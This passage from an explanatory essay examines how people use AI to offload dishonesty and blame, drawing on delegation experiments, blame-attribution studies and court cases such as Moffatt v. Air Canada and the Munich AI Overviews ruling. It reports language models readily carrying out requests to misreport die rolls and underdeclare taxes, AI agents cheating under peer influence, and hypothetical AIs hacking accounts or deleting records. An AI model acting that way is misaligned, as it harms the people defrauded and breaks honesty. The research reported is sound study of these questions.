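A second experiment, with 801 people, let participants choose between reporting for themselves and delegating. Honesty among those who delegated was about the same as in the first experiment, so the earlier results did not depend on forcing people to use a machine. About half delegated whichever kind of instruction they could give, although the researchers had predicted that more would do so when the instructions could be vague. People took advantage of deniability when they had it, but the prospect of it did not make them more likely to delegate.

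It isn't clear whether participants wanted to be able to deny cheating to themselves or to other people. In the experiment on advice, the rolls were private, so no individual lie could be detected. In this one, the rolls appeared on the screen and the researchers could check every report, so participants may have wanted to look honest to the researchers as well as to themselves.

### Dishonest requests to machines and to people

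People now mostly instruct AI systems in ordinary language, which can state an explicit rule or leave the goal vague. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* quotes a participant who hinted to the AI that earning a bit more would not make them too sad.

In their third study, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for both a human agent and a language model that would report die rolls for them. Participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. They did not ask the model to cheat significantly more often than they asked the human agent (p = 0.12).

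The researchers then gave the instructions to 975 human agents, who could earn a bonus for following them, and to GPT-4. Both almost always obeyed requests for honesty. When asked to cheat fully, GPT-4 complied 93 per cent of the time and the human agents 42 per cent, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. Many human agents gave up their bonus to report honestly.

A game about tax gave similar results. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their earnings for a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. GPT-4 carried out 61 per cent of the requests to declare nothing, and human agents carried out 26 per cent. In this game, participants did intend the machine to declare slightly less of their income, 82.9 per cent on average, compared with 85.0 per cent for the human agent. The difference was statistically significant, but independent raters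 who read the instructions saw no difference in dishonesty between the two sets.

So cheating can increase even if nobody becomes more willing to ask for it. Participants in the die game wrote 55 requests for full cheating to machines. At the rates above, GPT-4 would carry out about 51 of them and human agents about 23. Human agents limit cheating because they have consciences, and a firm that replaces them with software loses that restraint. If the manager had asked a colleague in human resources to send the Friday letters, the colleague could have refused.

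Köbis and colleagues also predict that delegation will become more common as it gets cheaper, which would increase the number of dishonest requests even if the proportion of requests that are dishonest stayed the same. But after trying every option, 74 per cent of their participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

### Paying to involve ChatGPT

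Köbis and colleagues made it easy to use a machine, whereas participants in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025) had to accept a much longer experiment to use one. Participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient, and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a code needed for payment. About 35 per cent chose to involve ChatGPT.

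Participants who involved the AI gave the recipient significantly less. This group also included more people classed as prosocial, who would normally give more and presumably feel worse about keeping the money. Participants who held the AI more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to involve it. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that involving the AI eased the discomfort of breaking a norm of fairness by acting selfishly, and that people accepted the delay to get this relief.

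Because participants chose whether to use ChatGPT, those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. Selfish people might have been more drawn to it, although the larger share of prosocial people among its users is evidence against that. It may instead have attracted prosocial people who had already decided to keep more than usual, in which case using it would have made them feel less guilty without changing how much they gave.

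Tontrup and Sprigman also ran a version in which an ordinary computer program replaced ChatGPT and followed the same steps. This helps rule out that people gave less just because they were giving through an intermediary, or because ChatGPT influenced the amount. But the experiment is a poor test of advice, because ChatGPT's role was to carry out the transfer. The result applies better to a manager who has software deliver a dismissal than to one who asks it whether to dismiss someone.

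In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), participants playing economic games could let ChatGPT decide for them. They delegated 42 per cent of decisions when the delegation was hidden from other players and 38 per cent when it was visible. If they had delegated mainly to have an excuse for others, they should have delegated more when it was visible. Part of the attraction was convenience, since people who delegated did not have to write a justification, but this was true in both cases. The small difference therefore suggests that participants expected other players to dislike delegation more than to excuse it.

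### Responsibility, norms or persuasion

An AI system might make people behave worse because they feel less responsible, because they come to think the behaviour is acceptable, or because the advice persuades them. The right remedy depends on which explanation is true. Reminding users that they are responsible, for example, would help only if the cause were that they feel less responsible.

Leib and colleagues asked participants to divide responsibility for their report between themselves and the adviser. Those who knew the source assigned an average of 28 per cent to an AI adviser and 27 per cent to a human one, and accepted the rest themselves. Participants who assigned more responsibility to the adviser did not report significantly higher rolls once the researchers accounted for participants' other views. This is evidence against the first explanation, but not strong evidence, because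 people can misjudge what influenced them, as Darley and Latané's bystanders seem to have done.

Dishonest advice did change beliefs about what is acceptable. On scales from 0 to 100, participants who had read it rated overreporting as more justifiable than those who had read honest advice (41 against 28), more common (76 against 67) and more appropriate (34 against 26). People who thought overreporting more common or more justifiable also reported higher rolls. When Leib and colleagues adjusted for these ratings and the one for responsibility, the estimated gap in reported rolls between dishonest and honest AI advice shrank from 0.59 to 0.40 points. Changed beliefs could therefore explain about a third of the gap.

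Even that third is uncertain, because participants gave the ratings after reporting their rolls. Someone who had just lied for money had a good reason to decide that lying was common and not so bad. Leib and colleagues acknowledge this and draw no causal conclusion. They could have learned more by asking some participants about norms after the advice but before the report.

Persuasion could explain much of the remainder. The advice was at least 50 words long and could contain arguments. If readers responded only to those arguments, the advice would have worked equally well from a person or an AI. In the trolley experiment described earlier, however, a bare recommendation changed moral judgements about as much as one with reasons. Honest advice also had no detectable effect, which suggests that people accept arguments more readily when the arguments favour what they already want. An experiment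 could separate persuasion from excuse by showing everyone the same arguments, presented to some as advice and to others as, for example, a list of things people have said about the game.

Persuasion can't explain the results with the dial, since the program gave no advice. A more natural explanation is that participants felt less responsible. Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, said in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?* that people have a moral compass but that delegating to AI makes it easier to ignore. But the team asked participants many questions about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern in the answers.

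Hüholt and Szech measured felt responsibility more directly, in a choice where participants had nothing to gain. Participants could give a mosquito net to one child or vitamin supplements to seven, or let someone else choose. In the first experiment, with 800 people, 17 per cent delegated when the delegate was an AI and 7 per cent when it was another participant. In the second, with 4,843 people in Germany and the United States, the shares were 28 and 18 per cent. People who delegated felt less responsible, by about three quarters of a point on a five-point scale when the delegate was a person and by about a full point when it was an AI. Because they chose to delegate, it is hard to tell whether delegating made them feel less responsible or whether people who already felt less responsible were more likely to delegate.

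The reasons participants gave in the first experiment suggest that more people delegated to the AI than to a person because they expected it to be more accurate. The group offered an AI delegate and the group offered a human one were the same size. The published percentages imply that 13 of the 68 people who delegated to the AI wanted to hand over responsibility, as did 12 of the 27 who delegated to a person. About 30 of those who delegated to the AI thought their delegate would decide better, compared with one of those who delegated to a person.

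Hüholt and Szech suspect that this confidence in AI was partly an excuse in itself. In the second experiment, some participants faced a real donation and others a hypothetical one. Those who could delegate to an AI rated its ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to a person rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. People therefore seem to think better of AI when they have a use for its judgement. The difference was small, but because the researchers assigned the conditions at random, it is better evidence than the reasons participants gave. It would also help explain why few people admit to wanting an excuse, since those who have persuaded themselves that the AI knows best don't think they are making one.

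### Whether the results hold for newer models

GPT-J, which wrote the advice about the die rolls, was far weaker than the assistants people use now. That may not matter, because participants followed its advice as readily as a person's. A newer model might write more persuasive advice, or it might decline to recommend lying. The experiment measured how people act after receiving dishonest advice, but not how often a current assistant would give it.

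The experiments with rules, examples and the dial used simple, purpose-built programs, so newer language models don't make them out of date. The compliance figures are more likely to go out of date. Besides GPT-4, Köbis and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all of which largely complied with requests for full cheating in the die game. When they added reminders about honesty to the instructions, GPT-4, the oldest of the four, mostly stopped cheating whichever reminder they used. The other three mostly kept cheating unless the user's message ended with an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, which a person who wants to cheat wouldn't add.

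Later models differ greatly in how readily they cheat. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) describes an experiment that gave teams of AI agents an opportunity to cheat. When the teammate meant to influence them stayed silent, none of the agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated, while all of those running on GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.6 Flash did. The experiment tested the influence of other AI agents, so it can't show which models would obey a person's request to cheat. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that models became more honest the longer they reasoned, so newer models that reason before they answer may be more honest, but it also measured the models' own honesty rather than their obedience.

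A single compliance rate for "AI" therefore no longer means much, and the effect of delegation on dishonesty probably depends on the product. A model that refuses dishonest requests would restore the restraint that human agents provide. A model that responded to a vague goal by asking whether to report the true rolls would also remove the user's deniability, because the user would have to answer. When participants had to spell out their rules, about three quarters chose to be honest.

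## How blame is divided among user, provider, model and victim

People who give an AI system a vague goal may feel less responsible for how it reaches that goal, but others may not agree, and can blame the user, the provider, the deployer, the AI itself or even the person harmed. In some experiments people blame the AI more than its user, while in others working with an AI increases the human's share of responsibility. The experiments differ in whether the AI advised or acted, whether blame had to add up to a fixed total, whether participants could blame the AI at all, and whether they judged themselves or someone else.

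### How an observer arrives at blame

Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe set out the Path Model of Blame in *A Theory of Blame* (2014). In this model, an observer first asks whether someone caused the harm, and blames nobody who didn't. The observer then asks whether the person meant to cause it. If so, the observer considers their reasons. If not, the observer asks whether the person had the obligation and the capacity to prevent the harm. Among people who cause harm by accident, those who had both get the most blame.

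The table applies these questions to the salesman who lost his job over approved medical leave.

| Party | Caused it? | Meant to punish approved leave? | Should have prevented it? | Could have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes | No | Yes, she was judging his record | Yes, by looking up the leave code |
| Firm | Partly, by supplying the chatbot | No | Yes, it had approved the leave | Yes, by labelling the leave clearly |
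| Provider | Partly, by building the chatbot | No | Debatable | Yes, by making the chatbot ask about unfamiliar codes |
| Chatbot | Partly, by recommending dismissal | No | Debatable | Yes, by asking what the code meant |
| Salesman | Only by being ill | No | No | Perhaps, by reminding her of his leave |

The question about intention is difficult because the manager did mean to dismiss the salesman. If he sees the dismissal as intentional, he will ask for her reasons, and the chatbot's recommendation becomes part of her justification. Her superior may instead see an accident caused by a misread spreadsheet. She can offer him the recommendation as an excuse, saying either that reading the records was the chatbot's job or that she couldn't have known it had misread them.

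In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well the model predicts people's judgements. They asked 199 Americans, acting as mock jurors, to answer yes-or-no versions of these questions about the user, provider and victim in invented AI accidents, and then to divide the fault among them. When participants' answers placed one party higher in the model than another, they assigned that party at least as much fault in 84 per cent of comparisons, against 58 per cent if the shares were shuffled at random. When their answers placed two parties level, they assigned shares within 10 points of each other in only 37 per cent of comparisons, against 27 per cent by chance.

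The model therefore ranks people by blame fairly well but poorly predicts how much blame each will get. An audience could decide that both the manager and the firm should and could have prevented the dismissal, yet still blame one far more than the other.

### Whether the AI advised or acted

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked 50 people about a user who told an AI system to make money. The system did so by hacking bank accounts. On separate scales from 0 to 100, participants blamed the AI (78) much more than the user (45). When they explained their ratings, they most often mentioned intention or foresight (26 per cent of responses), followed by autonomy (20 per cent) and norm-breaking (18 per cent).

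In further experiments, Carro and Lagnado changed who gave the instruction and how specific it was.

| What happened | Blame of the person | Blame of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The person told the AI to hack | 87 | 47 |
| The AI asked for money and the person chose to hack | 94 | 26 |
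| The AI told the person to hack | 87 | 57 |

Participants mostly blamed whoever had chosen the crime, except in the last row, where the AI gave the order but the person still got more of the blame. Acting on an order rather than choosing to hack reduced blame of the AI by 26 points but blame of the person by only 7. Carro and Lagnado think this is because people see AI as less autonomous. People may assume that it is easier for a person to refuse a machine's order than the reverse.

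The manager's case is closest to that last row, where "the AI told me to" reduced blame by about 7 points out of 94. But robbing a bank is obviously wrong, while a recommendation to dismiss someone for poor attendance isn't, so it might excuse her more.

People seem to assign an AI more responsibility when it does more of the work. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, Liu and Li (2026) had 300 adults read about a legal recommendation that gave too little weight to mitigating facts. The human reviewer's responsibility was rated 5.56 out of 7 on average when the AI had only searched and organised documents, 4.44 when it had made a recommendation that the reviewer could reject, and 3.87 when it had done most of the analysis. The AI's average ratings in the same three cases were 1.99, 3.22 and 4.76.

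About two thirds of the drop in the reviewer's responsibility came with the change from searching to advising. But the reviewer also had less authority and fewer chances to intervene in each successive version, so the drop may have little to do with AI itself. In the drunk-driving experiment described earlier, the judge made the final decision in every version, and following an algorithm did not reduce blame.

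People can hold an AI partly responsible even when it only passes on information. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) described a driver with an AI assistant that gave warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The 746 participants rated the driver's and the assistant's responsibility on separate scales from −100 to 100. In stories that ended in a crash, switching the assistant on lowered the driver's rating by 28 points and raised the assistant's by 47, but the driver's rating was still 68 points higher.

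Participants gave the assistant more credit than blame. When the driver avoided a crash, switching the assistant on raised its rating by 137 points, and participants considered it about as responsible as the driver. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated, and participants regarded it as a tool throughout.

Longin and colleagues then tested an ordinary warning device on 194 other people, using only the crash story. They found no significant effect on either rating and concluded that people share out responsibility only when a tool contains AI. The devices' own ratings clearly differed, falling by 14 points for the ordinary one and rising by 47 for the AI. The contrast is less clear for the driver, whose rating also fell with the ordinary device, by 17 points. The published confidence interval for that fall is 6 to 29 points, so any warning device may somewhat reduce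 the responsibility people assign to the driver.

Using AI can also increase the blame a user receives. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, an experiment with 1,802 people in four countries, British participants blamed people more for producing harmful content with a language model than without one.

### Teams of a person and an AI

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people assign more responsibility to someone whose teammate is an AI than to someone whose teammate is human. In four experiments, 1,801 participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loan applications. The story did not show which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility on a slider from 0 (all the teammate's) to 100 (all the judged person's).

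| Mistake | Person judged | Share with an AI teammate | Share with a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Falsified client finances | An employee | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| Wrong file numbers | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Loans that clients couldn't repay | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Discrimination | A colleague named Jo | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| Discrimination | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 |

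(In its text, the article gives the 65.6 as 64.6.)

The person's share of the responsibility was 7 to 14 points higher with an AI teammate than with a human one, whether the mistake was serious or minor. But participants didn't always hold the person more responsible than the AI. In the first row, they put slightly more than half of the responsibility on the AI, though less than they put on a human teammate.

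Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the result to autonomy. In their second experiment, participants saw the employee as more autonomous when compared with an AI than when compared with a colleague. This difference statistically accounted for about 5 points of the 12-point rise in the employee's responsibility. However, participants rated autonomy after responsibility, so some may have adjusted their autonomy ratings to fit the judgement they had just made. The researchers also hadn't registered their analyses in advance.

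Autonomy can also explain why the hacking experiment came out differently. Participants in that experiment were told explicitly that the AI had chosen an illegal method. Participants in the loan experiments didn't know who had chosen what, and many probably assumed that the human was in charge. In the Path Model's terms, they would have thought the human had the obligation and the capacity to prevent the mistake. If they had been told that the AI rejected the applicants against the employee's advice, the result might well have reversed.

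### Seeing a mind in the AI

Someone can see an AI as intelligent without thinking it is free to choose. In Nyilasy and colleagues' last experiment, participants rated how well the teammate could tell right from wrong, understand feelings, remember things and make plans. They rated the AI lower than the human colleague, but these ratings didn't explain how they divided responsibility.

In other studies, people who see more of a mind in an AI also blame it more. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo asked 180 people about incidents based on real ones, including a photo app that labelled Black people as gorillas. Participants divided the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government, and rated how much of a mind they saw in the AI on a seven-point scale. For each extra point on that scale, they gave the AI 3.8 percentage points more of the responsibility and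 the company 3.0 points less.

This was only a correlation, so Joo then made some AI systems seem more human. One had a name, a dog and a favourite film, and participants blamed it about 0.7 points more on a seven-point scale than an AI without those details. In a third study, the AI was called Tony, played the guitar and could "make intentional decisions". Its share of the responsibility rose and the company's fell, although the company still received more blame than Tony. Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and got p-values of 0.04 and 0.045. Neither result would have been significant with ordinary two-tailed tests.

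In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, participants gave an art-making AI more responsibility when the researchers described it as an agent instead of a tool. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an earlier experiment in which people blamed a robot more for a failure when it looked human. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between how much fault mock jurors gave an AI and how much of a mind they saw in AI (correlations of 0.11 and 0.12). But the researchers asked how much of a mind participants saw in the AI systems they used every day, and someone who sees little mind in their own chatbot may see more in one that deletes files on its own initiative.

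People also disagree about whether it makes sense to blame a machine. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 people. Participants blamed designers and users more when an AI's decision seemed unfair or harmful, but the perceived unfairness or harm had little or no effect on how much they blamed the AI. That depended mainly on whether they thought a machine could deserve blame. Participants who thought it could blamed the AI as much as the people involved, while the others did not blame it.

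The average blame rating can therefore be one that few people would give. In the first loan experiment, responsibility ratings varied much more with an AI teammate than with a human one (standard deviations of 33 and 24 points). The manager's excuse may work quite well on a superior who thinks chatbots can be at fault, but not at all on one who thinks they are only tools.

### Whether blame has to add up to 100

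Joo found that making the AI seem more human reduced the company's share of blame only in the two studies where all the shares had to total 100 per cent. In those studies, any increase for the AI had to come from someone else. When participants rated each party separately, blame of the company, the programmer and the government did not fall and, if anything, rose slightly. There is therefore little evidence that a provider can protect itself by giving its chatbot a personality.

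The slider in the loan experiments has the same limitation, because two different judgments would give the same result. Participants may have thought that an AI teammate made the person more responsible, as the paper's title suggests. Or they may have held the person equally responsible in both teams but thought that an AI deserved less blame than a human colleague. Longin and colleagues used separate scales, and their participants rated the driver as less responsible when an AI assistant was active than when it was inactive, but the study did not compare the assistant with a human passenger.

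A fixed total can't explain why participants blamed the AI more in the hacking case. Under a fixed total, the ratings of 78 and 45 would become shares of about 64 and 36 per cent, and the AI would still get most of the blame.

People can also blame one party less when others are involved, even if they don't have to divide a fixed amount of blame. In another version of the hacking story, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Participants rated each party separately, yet their blame of a user who had only asked for money was 28, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system. Naming a developer who had skipped security tests also lowered participants' ratings of that user, while their ratings of the AI stayed much the same.

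These comparisons used participants from different experiments, so some of the difference may come from who took part. But the pattern also depended on what the user had done, since splitting the AI in two made no significant difference to blame when the user had ordered the hack. Extra culprits seem to help people who made an innocent request more than people who asked for something wrong. The manager's question was fairly innocent, so mentioning the firm's unexplained leave codes might help her more than mentioning the chatbot again.

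### When people can't blame the AI

Participants can only blame the parties that an experiment lists. The slider in the loan experiments covered only the employee and the teammate, so participants who held the bank or the software company responsible had to assign that blame to one or both of them. Outside the laboratory, the AI may be the party left out, because a court can't make it pay.

Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to an AI's share of fault when people can no longer assign fault to the AI. They recruited Americans with at least a bachelor's degree and taught them a simplified legal test. An act counted as fault only if it was careless, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and similar harm was foreseeable.

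Each participant judged two of four cases. In one, a restaurant owner asked an AI to fix a slow website, and the AI deleted a neighbour's business records from a server they shared. In another, an editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI, which later reproduced passages for strangers. In the third, someone made a fake kidnapping call with a cloned voice. In the fourth, a man with kidney disease followed a friend's advice to fast along with an AI's diet plan.

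Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the provider and the AI. Of the 190 who passed an attention check in both cases, 69 (36 per cent) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. Participants faulted the AI more often when it had clearly contributed to the harm, in 37 per cent of judgements about the deleted records and 40 per cent of those about the novel, compared with 16 per cent for the kidnapping call and 10 per cent for the diet.

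One participant gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault for deleting records "without checking with anyone first". Another gave the AI that leaked the novel only 20 per cent, saying "it is up to the deployer to teach it that". So people who blame the AI differ over whether it acts for itself or as an extension of the company.

The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants who had first divided it the same way in the case of the novel each reassigned the AI's 15 per cent differently.

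| | Victim | Provider | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division, all three participants | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Second division, participant A | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second division, participant B | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Second division, participant C | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Participant A gave the AI's whole share to the provider. Participant B kept the other three in the same proportions and scaled them up to fill the gap, using

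new share = 100 × old share / (100 − AI's share).

The victim's share, for example, rose from 10 per cent to about 12 per cent (10/85). Participant C raised the victim's and the user's shares well beyond that and lowered the provider's.

Participant C clearly shifted blame towards the victim and the user, and participant A clearly did not. The estimate depends on whether B is counted as shifting blame. Nguyen and colleagues first counted every judgement in which the victim's or user's share rose by more than a very small amount, which includes B. On this measure, blame shifted in 71 (73 per cent) of the 97 judgements that had given the AI some fault. It went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17.

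They then counted only increases beyond what scaling up would produce. This excludes B and lowers the number to 26 of 95, or 27 per cent. (Two participants' judgements had given the AI all the fault, so there were no proportions to preserve.) Of the 26 shifts, 13 went to the user alone, 10 to the victim alone and 3 to both.

The range from 27 to 73 per cent therefore comes from a disagreement about where the AI's share of the blame should go, and a larger sample wouldn't narrow it. People who think a provider should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee will count the provider as escaping blame in 73 per cent of these judgements. One participant wrote that if a machine can't be accountable, "its creator should bear the burden". Anyone who instead treats the AI as a party that has dropped out, like a bankrupt defendant, will put the figure at 27 per cent.

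Both figures cover only judgements in which participants initially blamed the AI. As a share of all 389 judgements that passed the attention check, they come to about 7 and 18 per cent. Some of the shifts may also be ordinary changes of mind, since people who divide fault twice rarely give exactly the same answer. A control group that divided fault a second time with the AI still on the list would have shown how many.

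The blame that moved to users resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, though these users had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. Each victim had also done something a juror could hold against them. The neighbour had ignored two emails recommending backups, and the novelist had forgotten his publisher's advice about sharing files. The salesman did nothing like this, so an audience that couldn't blame the chatbot would have less reason to blame him instead.

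In a final round, most participants learned rules with a threshold, where a small change in fault could have large financial consequences, such as leaving the victim with nothing. A live calculator showed what each division would cost. Only 10 of 258 judgements crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had learned rules without a threshold. People who crossed it tended to offer a new argument about the facts and didn't mention the money. One participant cut the victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough for him to receive compensation, and gave the same reasons as before. The reasons people give for assigning blame may therefore leave out something that influenced their judgement.

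### Judging oneself and judging others

The manager will judge her own part in the dismissal, and people tend to be lenient with themselves. In their last experiment, Nyilasy and colleagues randomly assigned participants to imagine either themselves or Jo on the loan team. Participants gave themselves 8 points less responsibility than they gave Jo when the teammate was an AI, and 10 points less when the teammate was human. They were about equally willing to shift responsibility to an AI and to a human colleague.

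Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, emphasise how useful AI is as an excuse. They asked 391 Americans to imagine that they, or someone called Alex, had set a self-driving Tesla to its "Assertive" mode and that it had hit a pedestrian. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated their own part at −32.6 and Alex's at −36.0. They also thought the car had more awareness and control when it was theirs (3.9 against 3.5 on a seven-point scale). Dong and Bocian used this rating as a stand-in for the car's responsibility. In a second experiment, an AI advised someone on how to treat another person, and Dong and Bocian report that people again assigned more responsibility to the AI when judging themselves.

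Both sets of results can be right. People do seem to hold an AI more responsible when they are the ones in trouble, but the Tesla experiment had no version with a human driver, so it can't show that an AI is a better scapegoat than a person. The loan experiment included that comparison, and blaming an AI had no advantage over blaming a person.

The difference between judging oneself and judging others also can't explain why participants in the hacking case blamed the AI so much. The user was a stranger to them, which should have made them judge the user more harshly. If they had imagined giving the instruction themselves, they would probably have blamed the AI even more.

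These participants only imagined being responsible, and none had a job or reputation at stake. The manager does, so she may sincerely put more of the blame on the chatbot than her superior will.

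## Whether courts and employers accept "the AI did it"

If the salesman sues, a court can't order the chatbot to pay him, but the firm, the provider and the manager could each still blame it. Courts have mostly rejected that excuse from companies and professionals. They have been more willing to reduce the penalty for someone who promptly admits relying on AI.

### Air Canada and its chatbot

The best-known ruling against a deployer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt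 flew to Toronto and back for CA$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused it.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That phrase is his paraphrase, though people often quote it as the airline's own words. He called the argument remarkable and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

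The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded CA$650.88 in damages, which came to CA$812.02 with interest and fees.

Air Canada defended itself poorly. It gave no reason for its claim about agents, supplied no information about the chatbot and relied on contract terms without producing them. Moffatt won partly because the airline had not taken reasonable care, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly would have a better defence. But the decision suggests that blaming the chatbot is unlikely to succeed as a company's only defence.

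Other deployers defend themselves by claiming that their software played only a small role. In 2023, families of patients who had died sued the American insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it used an algorithm called nH Predict to wrongly deny care that doctors had approved. According to *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026), the families allege that the company knew the tool had a 90 per cent error rate and counted on fewer than 1 per cent of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. The case was still under way in April 2026.

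UnitedHealth's defence is nearly the opposite of Air Canada's. Even if it succeeds, the company would still be accountable for its reviewers' decisions. The dispute would then be about whether the reviewers had really reviewed each case or had only approved what the tool suggested.

### Google and the links nobody clicked

Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear with its search results. In January 2026, a search for a Munich publisher's name and the German word for "scam" produced an overview that began with "Yes". The overview accused the publisher of luring customers into unwanted subscriptions and linked it to disreputable companies it had no connection to. None of the sources the overview cited made that link. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the source listed first did not mention the publisher.

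The publisher and a subsidiary sought an injunction, and Munich Regional Court I (2026) granted most of it on 28 May. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats the banned claims. The injunction does not award damages.

German courts had held search engines liable for other people's content only after someone notified them of an obvious violation. Google asked for the same treatment, since its overviews summarise other people's pages. The judges refused because the overview used its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared in none of its sources. They also noted that the publishers could not sue the owners of those pages over claims the owners had never made. If Google only had to remove obvious violations, the publishers might have had no remedy against anyone.

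Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges accepted that this might be true but held that people remain liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with further research. German courts had already applied this rule to newspaper front pages, which many people read without turning to the article. The overview made sense by itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had little reason to check. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to verify every link.

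That last point applies to most AI products. A provider that sells a chatbot as a way to save time can't easily complain that users didn't redo the work themselves.

Using an algorithm to write the overview also counted against Google. German law protects opinions strongly, but the judges gave this one less weight because it did not express any person's conviction. Google was therefore responsible for the overview as its own statement, without the full protection a human author's opinion would have had.

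According to Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, the judgment is preliminary and Google told reporters that it would appeal. The judgment also concerns publishers who never used the overview, had not accepted Google's terms, and could not have checked it before strangers read it. The furniture manager, by contrast, chose to use the chatbot and had the records she needed to check its advice, so she would have a much weaker complaint against its provider.

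### How providers pass responsibility to users

Providers usually try to place responsibility on users in advance. In the consumer terms it adopted in December 2024, OpenAI told users to check answers for accuracy before relying on them. It also prohibited users from basing important decisions about a person, including employment decisions, on answers about that person. Under those terms, the manager should not have used the chatbot's answer to dismiss anyone. A firm's business licence may have different terms, and few employees read either. More will have seen the short warning near the chat box that the system can make mistakes.

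The same approach appears in court filings. In 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death and attributed the harm at least partly to his misuse of the product. It cited terms that barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. These are OpenAI's arguments, not court findings.

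A German court rejected a similar attempt to blame users after GEMA, a music rights society, sued OpenAI for copyright infringement because ChatGPT had reproduced song lyrics. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), LG München I held that the operator is liable for a model's outputs unless the user provoked them. Simple requests had been enough to produce the lyrics. That judgment is also under appeal. By its reasoning, a user who asks an ordinary question would not take over the provider's responsibility, but one who works to get around a safeguard might.

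The best argument for making users responsible is that they know things the provider can't. The manager could have looked up the leave code, while the provider had no access to the firm's files and no idea that anyone would lose a job over the answer. If providers had to pay for every mistake, users would have less reason to check, and providers might refuse to answer useful questions, which would make the product less useful for careful users too.

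The best argument against accepting this excuse is that only the provider can fix the system. A user who sees one wrong answer can't tell whether it is typical, while the provider can look for the same fault across millions of conversations. A general warning doesn't help the user much, because it appears beside right and wrong answers alike. If companies could avoid liability by using AI, they would also have a reason to replace people whose mistakes they must pay for. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted by Willison (2026), warns that this would reward companies for replacing human writers, lawyers and doctors with cheaper systems that "absolve employers whenever they make a mistake".

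The argument for holding users responsible is strongest when the user has the missing fact readily available and is making a serious decision about someone else, as the manager was. It is much weaker when checking an answer would mean redoing the whole task. It has almost no force against an outsider such as the Munich publisher, who neither read the warning nor chose to take the risk.

### Lawyers and invented citations

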